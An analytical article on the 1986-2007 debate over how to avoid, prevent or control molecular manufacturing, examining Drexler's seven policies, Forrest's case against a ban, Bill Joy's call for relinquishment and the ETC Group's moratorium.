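# Can a dangerous dual-use technology be avoided, prevented or controlled? The arguments of the nanotechnology debate

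## Molecular manufacturing and the four responses to it

Molecular manufacturing is a predicted technology for building objects by moving molecules into place under the control of a program, so that nearly every atom of the product sits where the designer wanted it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in 1986, and for about two decades engineers, lawyers, campaigners and arms-control scholars argued over what to do about it. Nobody had built such a system (nobody has yet), and scientists disagreed about whether anybody could. If it worked, it would make almost any product cheaply, including weapons. It would therefore be a dual-use technology, one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and the participants wanted to settle how to handle it before it existed.

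### Assemblers and nanofactories

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler started from living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes protein, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins small molecules together in the order they specify. Its existence shows that programmable machines of molecular size can work. But a ribosome can make only protein, and Drexler proposed a more general device, which he called an assembler. It would be a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, and it would take reactive molecules from a conveyor and bond them to a workpiece wherever its program directed. It could build things from diamond, metal or ceramic. It could also build more assemblers, since an assembler is an arrangement of atoms too.

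The design changed within a few years. Drexler later explained, in a letter for the anniversary edition *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), that further study had shown tiny self-copying machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a factory instead, which came to be called a nanofactory. Its molecular devices stay fixed inside a larger machine, perhaps the size of a desktop appliance, and cannot work outside it. One version, described in *Nanofactory* on the website Molecular Assembler, needs a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas or propane, traces of a few other elements, electric power and cooling. Drexler estimated that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in a few hours or less. One of his examples was a roll of hundreds of square metres of tough sheeting that converts sunlight to electricity. With feedstock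 at a dollar per kilogram, it would cost about one cent per square metre.

None of this resembles the nanotechnology now on sale. According to Drexler's letter, researchers who already worked on small particles, thin coatings and fine fibres found that calling their work "nanotechnology" multiplied interest in it, and the word came to refer to that work. The campaign organisation ETC Group listed transparent sunscreens, crack-resistant paints, stain-repellent fabrics and scratchproof eyeglasses among the resulting goods. These nanomaterials do carry risks. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology* (2009) explains that they have far more surface for their mass than ordinary materials, and that chemical and biological reactions happen at surfaces, so a substance may become more reactive, and perhaps more harmful, when it is made very fine.

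Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by an American grant-making organisation, distinguishes molecular manufacturing from nanomaterials such as the particles in sunscreen. Nanomaterials offer no programmable way to manufacture large objects, and the reviewers knew of no argument that they could cause a global catastrophe, though they did know of such arguments about molecular manufacturing. Using the word "nanotechnology" for both caused a good deal of confusion in the debate, since a demand to halt it might concern skin creams or self-copying machines.

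### One machine, then 68 billion

The hopes and the fears both rest on a calculation in the fourth chapter of *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined a replicator, a machine able to copy itself, made up of several assembler arms, a reader for the instruction tape, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. He estimated that the parts would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. He also assumed that the replicator would work at a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. At that speed it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or a little under seventeen minutes.

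Each copy can build more copies, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds, reaching 2^(*t*/1000) after *t* seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings and produces 2^36, or 68,719,476,736, machines. If only the first machine did any building, it would make 36 copies in that time, and a century's output would amount to a visible speck. Drexler calculated that the doubling machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. His arithmetic is correct. If the average atom weighs about as much as carbon, one replicator has a mass of about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so a ton of them takes about 65 doublings (eighteen hours) and the mass of the Earth takes about 138 (thirty-eight hours).

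Drexler added that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before then. The example shows only how fast growth would be while materials, energy and space last.

The nanofactory design eliminated the loose, self-sufficient machine but kept this growth. *Nanosystems*, as quoted by Open Philanthropy, lists among its capabilities a production system that can double its own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. At that pace, one factory would become 1,024 in about twenty-eight hours if someone supplied the feedstock, power and cooling.

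People expected abundance because a ton of replicators, once reprogrammed, could build a ton of something else about as fast as it could copy itself, using ordinary materials and no labour. Drexler described a rocket engine that would grow in a vat in less than a day and weigh less than a tenth as much as a metal one. Forrest, in *Regulating Nanotechnology Development* (1989), expected nearly free food, machines that would clean up toxic waste, and an end to death from disease and ageing. The same reasoning applies to arms. A state could duplicate its existing weapons in better materials and enormous numbers, or make new ones. Forrest's examples of new weapons included virus-like devices that recognise people by their genetic code and attack or spy on them.

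### Accident, misuse and a sudden lead

At least three separate fears ran through the debate, and they call for different remedies.

One danger was an accident in which self-copying machines spread through the environment and consume the living world, a scenario for which Drexler popularized the name "gray goo". He thought that tough, omnivorous replicators could outcompete bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He also thought that builders could readily avoid making any by mistake, either by limiting a replicator to a fixed number of copies or by making it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. Forrest likewise saw little danger from an escaped assembler unless somebody had designed it to live outdoors. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, published in *Times Higher Education*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational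 debate and diverted attention from strategic competition between states. Open Philanthropy reports his later view that gray goo could come about only by deliberate design, which would make it a weapon rather than an accident.

Deliberate misuse worried Forrest more. His main concern was theft, because anyone who stole a general-purpose assembler could use it to make as many more as they liked. Open Philanthropy's reviewers imagined a similar risk from nanofactories, with a small group mass-producing drones or uranium-enrichment centrifuges without a noticeable industrial base. Governments could misuse the technology too. Drexler feared that states would fill their territory with miniature surveillance devices and, worse, that they would no longer need their people as workers and so have less reason to keep them alive.

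The danger that most shaped the policy arguments was that one state might suddenly gain a military lead. Engineers can design products for assemblers before any assembler exists, which Drexler called design-ahead, so the plans for an arsenal may be ready when the first assembler works. That assembler would then copy itself to provide the factories within days. The arsenal would be made from common elements, whereas nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix, who had founded the small Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, put an arms race leading to global war among the main risks. This could happen without anyone making a mistake or breaking a law, if one government fears that another will get the technology first. Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy that a country might use force to stop a rival from acquiring it.

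Safe design can deal with accidents, but it doesn't stop someone from stealing the technology. Locks and policing may stop a thief, but not a rival government with its own laboratories. A proposal that seems to deal fully with one of these dangers can be nearly irrelevant to another, and some of the disagreements in the debate were between people who had different dangers in mind.

### The course of the debate

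- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, which deals with the dangers of artificial intelligence alongside those of assemblers.
- 1989: Forrest writes his paper on regulation for a course in law, technology and public policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He cites estimates that the first assembler will arrive between 2000 and 2030.
- February 1999: The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, two small organisations devoted to the technology, hold a weekend workshop in Monterey, California. The result is a voluntary code for developers, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*.
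- April 2000: Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warns in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten human survival. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reaches far more readers than the specialists had. The next month he takes part in a Foresight discussion of the Guidelines.
- January 2003: ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) brings the call for a moratorium. In June the group sponsors a meeting at the European Parliament.
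- November 2003: The US Congress passes the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorises nearly $3.7 billion for research. President George W. Bush signs it in December.
- 2006 and 2007: Collections of essays take up the question of regulation. In one of them, *Nanoethics*, Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, proposes a worldwide regulatory regime for genetic, molecular and information technologies.

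### Four responses

The proposals made in these years fall into four groups: avoidance, prevention, control and broad governance. This division is only meant to make the arguments easier to compare, and the participants grouped the options differently. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who had attended the Monterey workshop, counted three options: prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation combined with vigorous civilian research. He thus treated a ban on the whole technology and a ban on its worst forms as one option, while the fourfold division separates them.

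Avoidance means not developing the technology at all, whether through personal restraint, a moratorium or a ban on research. Joy called this "relinquishment", meaning giving up certain lines of research. The plainest example is ETC Group's 2003 proposal. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group wanted to shut down all research and development on molecular manufacturing, and separately asked for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Other accounts blurred the two demands. Scientific American's *Nanotech*, for example, describes a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until laboratories had standard rules for handling nanoparticles, which would cover more research than the proposed shutdown but be much more temporary.

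Prevention allows the technology but forbids specific dangerous forms or uses of it before they exist. It could, for example, ban machines that can copy themselves in the open environment. The Foresight Guidelines include such a rule, but only as a professional norm. A treaty could make the rule binding on states, though the workshop's participants did not endorse this as a group.

Control means that one group holds the technology and limits what everyone else can do with it, through a lead, secrecy, technical locks or defences. The group that first gains the technology, which Drexler called the "leading force", could give the public "limited assemblers". These would make houses, computers or toothbrushes on demand, and nobody without special tools could reprogram them to make weapons. The public would get most of the wealth, while the leading force would keep the general-purpose assemblers.

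Broad governance combines professional norms, regulation, open research, courts and international bodies. In an early example, Forrest proposed that private standards bodies write safety rules and a new federal agency review risky devices. Developers would have to give notice before building such a device, as American law already required for new chemicals. Regulation would tighten as the first assembler came closer to being built, stay strict through the most dangerous years, and relax once defences were in place.

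Few writers kept to a single response. Forrest's regulations presuppose two technologies that fall under the control response: a sealed laboratory from which no assembler can escape, and an "active shield", Drexler's name for an automated defence that can stop dangerous machines but cannot attack. In *Revolution in a Box*, an interview on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology placed itself between "resignation" and "relinquishment". It wanted rapid development with precautions against both an arms race and a monopoly. Drexler considered restraint, suppression, treaties, conquest, unilateral advance and cooperation, found each inadequate alone, and combined several into his own strategy.

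## Drexler's argument that the technology could be neither stopped nor dominated

Drexler spends most of "Strategies and Survival", the twelfth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, examining seven policies in turn. He was writing during the Cold War, and by "we" he means the democracies, which he believed were ahead in software and biotechnology and which faced a hostile Soviet Union. His reasons are much the same for artificial intelligence as for molecular manufacturing.

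The chapter depends on Drexler's earlier conclusion that a dangerous period will follow the first working assembler, however carefully its makers prepare. He argued that dangerous replicators will be far simpler to design than machines that can stop them, much as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and that engineers will need assemblers to build the defences. A policy therefore has to either prevent that period or get people through it.

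### Four ways of stopping the research

The mildest policy is personal restraint, where researchers decline work that leads toward dangerous capabilities. Drexler dismisses it in three sentences, arguing that most people will refrain anyway because they are not researchers, and that others will do the work that a scrupulous chemist turns down.

According to Reynolds, who draws on Ed Regis's book *Nano* (1995), Drexler at first kept quiet about his idea because he feared the dangers it might lead to. He gave this up when he saw that other people could have the same idea. He later learned that the physicist Richard Feynman had set out the basic principles decades earlier, and had remarked that the ability to work at the atomic level was a development he thought nobody could avoid. Drexler concluded that the only responsible course was to guide something that would happen anyway. The episode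 supports part of this conclusion, since one person cannot suppress an idea by keeping quiet if someone else reaches it independently. But Feynman's talk had been in print since 1960, and Drexler worked out much of the idea in the late 1970s before he came across it, so it seems that the idea could also go nearly twenty years without anyone doing much about it.

Drexler wrote at much greater length about local suppression, meaning laws against certain kinds of research in one city, country or alliance. He thought a campaign for such laws might succeed, and that success would be dangerous. A popular movement can halt research only where the people hold power, so its greatest possible victory would leave a more repressive state to develop the technology first. He contrasted this with unilateral nuclear disarmament, which he granted makes some sense. Nuclear weapons can destroy an army, but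 they cannot occupy a country or govern its people, so a disarmed population could still resist. The owner of assemblers could seize and rule (or exterminate) even "a nation of Gandhis". He thought a failed campaign would also do harm, by using up activists' energy and setting them against researchers who shared their worries. He still expected local suppression to attract people, because it resembles stopping a local polluter, which does reduce local pollution.

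A verifiable worldwide ban seemed more promising to Drexler, since it would bind the repressive states too, but he judged it "almost impossible" to negotiate and enforce. He gave two reasons, both drawn from a comparison with nuclear weapons. First, negotiators can define a ban on nuclear technology because it needs certain isotopes of rare metals, which sets it apart from other industry. Biochemistry leads to molecular manufacturing by small steps, each with medical, military and economic benefits, so there is no natural place to stop, and it is hard to see when every government would want to. Second, reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so inspectors can limit the size of a secret force even if they miss some of it. Replicators are microscopic, and no inspector could be sure that some laboratory, or eventually some hacker in a basement, was not close to a breakthrough.

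If governments would not agree to a halt, one of them might try to impose it by military means. Drexler thought that military pressure alone would fail, because the government applying it would have the same trouble verifying compliance. It would have to conquer and occupy its rivals, who had nuclear weapons. If it succeeded, everyone would have to trust a conqueror with massive military and technological power, which it had just shown itself willing to use, to suppress its own research and watch the whole world forever. Once its vigilance slipped, a threat would emerge in secret, in a world where nobody had been free to work openly on defences. Drexler had similarly argued in the previous chapter that only detailed policing "on a totalitarian scale" could hold off independent development indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the threat it was meant to prevent.

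### Racing, balancing and sharing

The opposite policy is an all-out national effort to develop the technology first. Drexler objected that the democracies probably could not keep such an effort completely secret, since too many people would work on it for too many years. The Soviet leadership would find out, and if the work belonged to a secret military programme, Soviet analysts would fear a subtle and decisive weapon, perhaps a programmable germ. The leadership might then choose to attack while it still could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) similarly argues that if adversaries see American development of artificial intelligence as a severe enough threat, the risk of extreme preventive action may rise, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. It suggests that the United States could lower the risk by demonstrating that it would not use the technology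 to threaten other nations' survival. Drexler likewise advised keeping the lead while adopting policies that plainly threaten nobody.

The danger could arise even without a hostile superpower. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with co-authors, describes a scenario in which all the competitors are allies. Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods quiet for commercial reasons. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles, and a programme with money from the US Department of Defense follows a year later. None of these countries seems particularly hostile, but military planners have to consider what other countries could do, whatever those countries intend, and they keep finding ways in which the most advanced power could safely disarm the rest. Defences look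 possible in principle, but not in time. The story ends before it is clear whether the negotiators or the weapons designers will finish first. The scenario is fictional, but it gives a reason to expect that the problem would outlive the Cold War.

Drexler doubted that rivals could keep each other in check as the nuclear powers had for four decades. He argued that in the past a country could lag several years behind and still keep a rough military balance, but that with swift replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". A day could matter this much because replicators multiply exponentially. A production system that doubles every 10,000 seconds, the figure from *Nanosystems*, doubles 8.64 times in a day. A rival that started a day later with the same equipment would face about 400 times its own capacity, provided that the leader did not run short of feedstock or power.

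However, that ratio lasts only while the leader is still growing. Once both countries reach the limits of their territory and materials, the laggard has lost only a day. That day would be fatal only if the leader already had finished designs for weapons and was ready to use them at once. Drexler's idea of design-ahead could provide the designs. Whether a government would attack within hours of gaining an advantage depends on politics, not on the doubling time.

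The last policy on the list is for the democracies and the Soviet bloc to develop the technology together, sharing tools and information. Drexler thought this more practical than it sounded. In arms-control talks, each side tries to hinder the other and has an incentive to twist the words of the agreement. The talks also divide each camp, because some groups want limits and others exist to build weapons. Engineers on a joint project, by contrast, work toward something both sides want, and they communicate in mathematics and diagrams. The United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s and made tentative plans for a shared space station before relations soured. Drexler also argued that a verified ban would require much the same relationship, because each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and intimately. Anyone who thinks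 such a ban feasible can therefore hardly dismiss cooperation as unrealistic.

Drexler considered cooperation insufficient, though he judged it less harshly than attempts to stop research. He argued that it might keep the two sides in balance, but that this could be like the balance between two gunmen with their weapons drawn, where the one who shoots first survives. Joint development might give both sides fearsome weapons but no shield against them. It would also do little about other powers, hobbyists and accidents.

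### What he kept

At the end of the chapter, Drexler returned to most of these policies but gave them a smaller role. He argued that personal restraint, local action, selective delay, international agreement, unilateral strength and international cooperation could all help to develop active shields. From the attempts to stop research, he kept mainly "selective, intelligently targeted delay", which would postpone threats until people were prepared for them. He also thought pressure from alert activists was essential, as long as they used it to guide the advance and not to halt it.

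Drexler also argued that the democracies should keep a lead comfortable enough to proceed with caution, because people who think they are losing a race may panic. They should use the time to build trustworthy institutions, and rely on sealed laboratories and some secrecy until the shields are finished. They should keep the initiative while threatening hostile powers as little as possible. To do this, they should make the institutions as open as their mission allows, invite the Soviets to participate, and leave every government in control of its own territory. The invitation would offer some reassurance even if the Soviets refused it. Opponents would then presumably see no advantage in attacking, and the democracies could probably do without cooperation if they had to.

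Drexler therefore rejected an all-out race without giving up the lead. This position is uneasy, and more so because his previous chapter predicts that if the outcome of an arms race is in doubt, the leading force will likely use its temporary but overwhelming advantage to ensure that no opponent catches up. This is hard to distinguish from suppression by force, which he rules out a few pages later, partly because nobody could trust the conqueror. A Soviet planner who read both chapters would have had good reason to doubt the promise about territory.

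### Forrest's case against a ban

In 1989 Forrest similarly argued that the expected benefits, and the fear that somebody else would gain military superiority, would create enormous pressure to develop the technology. It was unlikely that all nations would agree to a ban. Even if they did, compliance would be nearly impossible to verify, because researchers could easily hide their work in small laboratories.

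Forrest added to Drexler's case mainly by showing how much science a ban would have to cover. Progress, alone or in combination, in molecular chemistry, protein engineering, molecular biology or scanning tunnelling microscopy (which uses a fine tip to image and move single atoms) would bring an assembler closer. Forrest counted at least three distinct ways to develop a general-purpose assembler. Engineers could follow each in stages, using crude assemblers to build better ones, or could try to build the general machine directly. To close every route, a ban would have to cover a large fraction of scientific research, including computational chemistry. Drexler had argued that negotiators could find no natural place to draw the line, and Forrest said that a line early enough to work would stop a great deal of research unrelated to weapons.

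Forrest then argued that blocking or slowing the work in the United States or other democracies would make it more likely that a country without a free press developed the technology first, and that such a country might use it to oppress its neighbours. He therefore concluded that efforts to slow progress only threatened freedom at home. However, the two foreign programmes he named were both in Japan, a democracy with a free press. His evidence showed that others were working on the technology, but not that a repressive country was likely to succeed first. He recommended that policymakers assume the technology would arrive within about ten years, sooner than most people expected, and concentrate on guiding it.

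### The premises and what depends on them

Between them, Drexler and Forrest rely on four factual premises:

- Many lines of research lead to molecular manufacturing, so that closing one leaves the others open.
- Each small step along the way pays for itself.
- Researchers can hide the work from inspectors.
- A short lag behind the leader is decisive.

The premises do not all matter equally. The table sets out which of them Drexler needs for each of his objections.

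| Policy | What the objection depends on |
|---|---|
| Personal restraint | Many routes; each step pays, so others carry on |
| Local suppression | Each step pays, so other countries carry on; a short lag is decisive |
| Worldwide ban | All four |
| Suppression by force | Researchers can hide the work, so only occupation would do |
| Unilateral advance | A short lag is decisive, so rivals may strike first; a large project cannot stay secret |
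| Balance of power | A short lag is decisive |
| Cooperative development | A short lag is decisive; outsiders can work in secret |

The premise that a lag would be decisive appears in five of the seven rows. If a country could fall a year behind without mortal danger, the world could tolerate some cheating on a ban. A moratorium in one country would be a gamble rather than a disaster, and a balance of power might hold for as long as it had with nuclear weapons. Only the objections to personal restraint and to conquest would remain largely intact. Much of the argument therefore depends on a prediction about how fast an untried technology would grow and how quickly governments would exploit it. By contrast, Forrest could point to the laboratories of his day to support the claim that many sciences contribute to the work.

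The objection to local suppression also depends on there being a rival that would use the technology for conquest. In 1986 that rival was the Soviet Union. Drexler noted in his letter for the anniversary edition that it had since fallen, leaving the United States as the unchallenged military power. The objection may still hold with another country as the rival, but that needs a separate argument.

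Drexler's two uses of secrecy are harder to reconcile. He argues against a ban because a laboratory could be on the verge of a strategic breakthrough without anyone else knowing, but he argues against a national crash programme because it would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret. He could reply that democracies leak more than their rivals do, and that a spy needs only a rough idea of what is happening while a treaty inspector needs near certainty. Both replies have some merit. But if the first breakthrough takes a large staff and many years, it is the hardest to hide, and the hacker in the basement becomes a worry only after other people have made the tools cheap. Drexler does not consider the possibility that inspectors might be able to check a ban fairly well at the start and hardly at all later on.

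### Policies missing from the list

Drexler argues by elimination, which works only if his list of options is complete, but the list leaves out at least two policies that others later proposed.

When Drexler discusses bans, he means bans on the whole technology. The Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* proposes something narrower, relinquishment "at the right level". Its example is the rule in the Foresight Guidelines against machines that can copy themselves outside a controlled environment. Drexler's objection about drawing a line is much weaker here, because the rule prohibits a fairly definite kind of machine and allows the research leading up to it. His objection that every step brings rewards is also weaker, because his later nanofactory does without such machines and an honest manufacturer would give up very little. A government that wanted the machines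 as weapons would still have reason to build them, and could still hide them.

Drexler also leaves out regulation as a separate policy. Forrest proposed it for the United States and Hughes for the whole world. Drexler calls for better institutions in his conclusion, so he was hardly against regulation, but he never tests it as he tests the other policies.

Another difficulty is that Drexler examines the policies one at a time. A treaty that would fail alone may still be worth having if the same governments also keep a lead and work on defences. His own synthesis relies on this reasoning, since it consists largely of policies he finds inadequate by themselves. To rule out a ban or a long delay, he would have to show that no combination of policies that includes one could work, and he does not try to show this.

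### "Not for ever" and "not more slowly"

Drexler moves between the claim that the technology cannot be held back forever and the much stronger claim that it can hardly be slowed. In his eleventh chapter he argues that delaying tactics cannot hold indefinitely, because the human desire for power will drive other groups to succeed in the end. The twelfth closes with a warning that lists blocking research among the "deadly pseudo-solutions", and at the start of the thirteenth he writes that people cannot do much to slow the growth of technology. The first claim does not support the second, because a technology that will eventually arrive might still be delayed, and the delay might be worthwhile.

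This way of thinking was common in the field. Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, finds unusual variants of technological determinism in nanotechnology and attributes them to the field's roots in futurist traditions. Technological determinism is roughly the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. But one can accept a good deal of determinism and still care about timing. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If this is even approximately true, Sandberg expects that somebody will eventually develop cheap and deadly technologies despite attempts to ban them. But he argues that the order in which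 technologies arrive is often open and can matter enormously. For instance, there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. He recommends advancing technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Drexler's selective delay looks like an early form of the same idea.

Drexler therefore needs more than inevitability to show that slowing down is a mistake. He argues that democracies that slow down lose the lead, but this applies only if they slow down alone, since a slowdown shared by all the leading countries would leave their order unchanged. Forrest's warning about attempts to "block or slow" the work has the same limit. Drexler would presumably answer that someone would cheat and that a small head start would be enough, which again relies on the premise of the decisive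 lag.

What Drexler wrote about defences implies a better argument. If engineers need assemblers to build active shields, then postponing the first assembler by ten years also postpones the shields, and the dangerous period is just as long when it comes. This is a reason to prefer selective delay to a general one, but a general delay would still have some value. It would give people more time to make the preparations Drexler wanted before the breakthrough, which were to establish sound institutions, develop better methods of judging technical facts, and design as much of the defences as possible in advance.

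Drexler is also vague about how to target the delay. If no line separates modern biochemistry from molecular manufacturing, it is not obvious how anyone could pick out the research to hold back. His clearest examples are of delay after the breakthrough. The leading force could destroy the records of how it made the first crude assemblers, so that latecomers would have to repeat the work, and it could hand out limited assemblers so that few people would have an economic reason to try. The best defence of selective delay before the breakthrough is probably that it may still gain some time even if it misses a laboratory, whereas a ban with the same gap may have failed.

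*Unbounding the Future* made buying time the chief purpose of regulation. The Foresight Institute's *Safety accidents and abuse*, another chapter of that book, assumes that someone will escape regulation and arms control and use molecular manufacturing to make new weapons. Drexler and his co-authors hoped that protective systems would be ready by then, after several decades of peaceful development, or perhaps a few years with help from smart machines. They wanted rules that caused legitimate researchers little difficulty, because very tight ones would push people to work underground. They wanted the delay because they still believed that nobody could stop the technology for good. Drexler's list of policies, however, does not include a temporary slowdown agreed on by rival governments.

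## The case for not developing the technology

Drexler and Forrest discussed a halt to research only to reject it. Bill Joy, who had spent his career building the kind of computers that molecular engineers would need, argued for one. The ETC Group made a separate case three years later. Joy feared that the technology would end up in everybody's hands, while the ETC Group feared that a few corporations would own it.

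### Joy's argument

Joy began by comparing the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. In an October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which he later expanded into the *Wired* essay, he observed that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had often required large-scale activity, such as processing uranium, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. He considered this a great advantage. The new technologies would be much harder to control because small groups could use them.

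Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes Joy's prediction that individuals could use new technologies to cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials, because "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." People can copy that knowledge freely, without the mining and refining that uranium requires. Joy expected computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 by about 2030, and thought a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

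Self-replication removes the limit on how much harm one person can do. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy compared a replicator to influenza, which makes more of itself in each person it infects. Unlike bombs, which a factory must build one by one, replicators copy themselves, so a person needs to make only the first one. Whoever releases it probably cannot recall it.

The number of people with this power is therefore crucial. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview published soon after the essay, Joy said that only the American and Soviet governments had been able to destroy civilisation in the nuclear age. He said that many companies having such power would be difficult to manage but not inconceivable. He considered it morally unacceptable to give it to everyone in the world.

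A simple calculation, which is not Joy's, shows how the risk grows with the number of people who hold the technology. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.0002 per cent with two holders, 0.1 per cent with a thousand and 99.995 per cent with ten million. Even if *p* were ten times smaller, the risk with ten million holders would still be 63 per cent. The calculation assumes that one release is enough and that no defence stops it. Joy accepted both assumptions, since he thought a defence would have to be perfect.

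He was less consistent about who would be to blame. He told Salon that he was worried about "crazy people", not commercial companies. But he told Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac than about a normal business venture that ended in an unforeseen disaster. Keeping the technology inside reputable companies would help keep it from malicious people but do little to prevent such an accident.

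Joy's claim about knowledge also applies only to a mature technology. Until someone has built an assembler, the work requires laboratories, instruments and skilled staff as well as knowledge. This arguably helps his case, since there is then a period when the dangerous knowledge is still hard to get. He thought scientists had missed the equivalent period for nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, roughly fifteen years too late in his view.

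### What relinquishment would involve

In *Wired*, Joy described relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. It required broad agreement. He wrote that if humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was heading, people might understand what they can and should give up. Without that agreement, he foresaw an arms race that would be very hard to end.

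Joy admitted in the essay that verifying relinquishment would be difficult, but he did not think it impossible, because negotiators had already done relevant work for the Biological Weapons Convention and other treaties. Inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale and in commercial laboratories, where inspections would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He therefore wanted scientists to help by adopting a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and by reporting, even at high personal cost, colleagues who broke the agreement.

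According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already proposed such an oath for scientists, engineers and executives. Signatories vow to practise their profession "with conscience and dignity". The vow is so general that a chemist developing an assembler to treat cancer could probably take it without hesitation. An oath would need to name the forbidden work to be of much help to an inspector.

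Joy made other suggestions, usually tentative, in talks and interviews. He told Salon that if individuals cannot be free to use anything so powerful, society has to restrict their actions, the information or the tools. One possibility was a secret patent, which would let a company keep its rights to research on a dangerous virus without publishing the details. He doubted that courts could enforce such a patent and thought it might make matters worse. Castillo reports in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* that at Harvard in May 2000 Joy stopped short of proposing a body to oversee technology, but suggested that the law would need to distinguish more precisely between speech and weapons, and that Americans might have to amend their Constitution.

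Dixon complained that Joy offered little practical advice beyond relinquishment. That seems fair, as Joy never specified which experiments in molecular research should stop. The danger he described would also make a ban hard to enforce. If a small group needs only knowledge to build a replicator, it can ignore a ban, and inspectors will struggle to find it. His best reply would be that a ban should come early, while progress still depends on large laboratories and before the knowledge exists for anyone to copy. But an early ban has to cover much more science, most of it harmless.

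### The ETC Group's moratorium

The ETC Group wanted the public to decide whether a new technology should go ahead, and to do so before companies had built an industry around it. It asked the heads of state attending the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials (ETC Group, 2002). In January 2003, *The Big Down* repeated this request and added that molecular manufacturing must not proceed, "even in the laboratory", without broad societal understanding and assessment. This demand was conditional, although the trade press called it a shutdown.

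One of ETC Group's two main grounds was that companies were selling particles that nobody had properly tested. In its April 2003 release *Size Matters!*, the researcher Kathy Jo Wetter said that neither European nor North American governments seemed to have any rules to protect the people who made or used the particles. The group had also commissioned the toxicologist Vyvyan Howard to review the literature. According to Reason's *The Smaller the Better*, a magazine article opposing the moratorium, Howard examined 27 studies and concluded that fairly harmless substances may become toxic as very small particles. Jim Thomas, an ETC programme manager, told Scientific American that a pause to agree on laboratory procedures did not have to be very long.

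Reason replied that people already breathe nanoparticles from fires, sea spray and engines, about 10,000 of them in each cubic centimetre of city air. This is not very reassuring, since the article also acknowledges that particulate pollution raises the risk of lung and heart disease. Kevin Ausman, who directed a centre at Rice University that studied the effects of nanomaterials, gave a better reply. He argued that nanomaterials were such a broad category that waiting for proof of absolute safety would mean never developing any of them, and that researchers should assess the risks while developing the uses. In any case, the toxicity of particles is no reason to halt research on molecular manufacturing.

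The group's other argument, about corporate power, does apply to molecular manufacturing. The ETC Group feared that companies would monopolise a method of manufacture that underlies both living and non-living matter. It wrote that working-class wages in Britain tended to fall between 1760 and 1845. It added that the height of young military recruits fell in several countries during their industrial revolutions, and in some cases took as much as a century to recover. The group concluded that a new technology can widen the gap between rich and poor when an unjust society adopts it, however useful it might be elsewhere. It still called the potential for clean and inexpensive production "enormous".

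The group proposed an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies to assess technologies before their introduction, with national and local procedures open to citizens. Evaluators would begin by asking who owns and controls a technology, who benefits from it, who is liable for harm, and how it could be recalled. A new United Nations centre would monitor corporate power, because the UN had disbanded its centre on transnational corporations in the early 1990s.

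The historical evidence shows that ordinary people may wait a long time for their share of the gains. This supports taxes, public ownership or limits on patents more obviously than it supports stopping laboratory work. The group would presumably answer that citizens have the most influence before an industry exists. Its complaint that nanomaterials were on sale before any rules existed gives that answer some support.

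A pause on nanomaterials can end when laboratories have agreed on procedures and toxicologists have done their tests. It is harder to say when the moratorium on molecular manufacturing would end. The group required broad understanding first, but it also held that people need a full generation to understand what a new technology will do. They can hardly gain much of that understanding while work on the technology is banned. The moratorium could easily become permanent, although the group did not ask for that.

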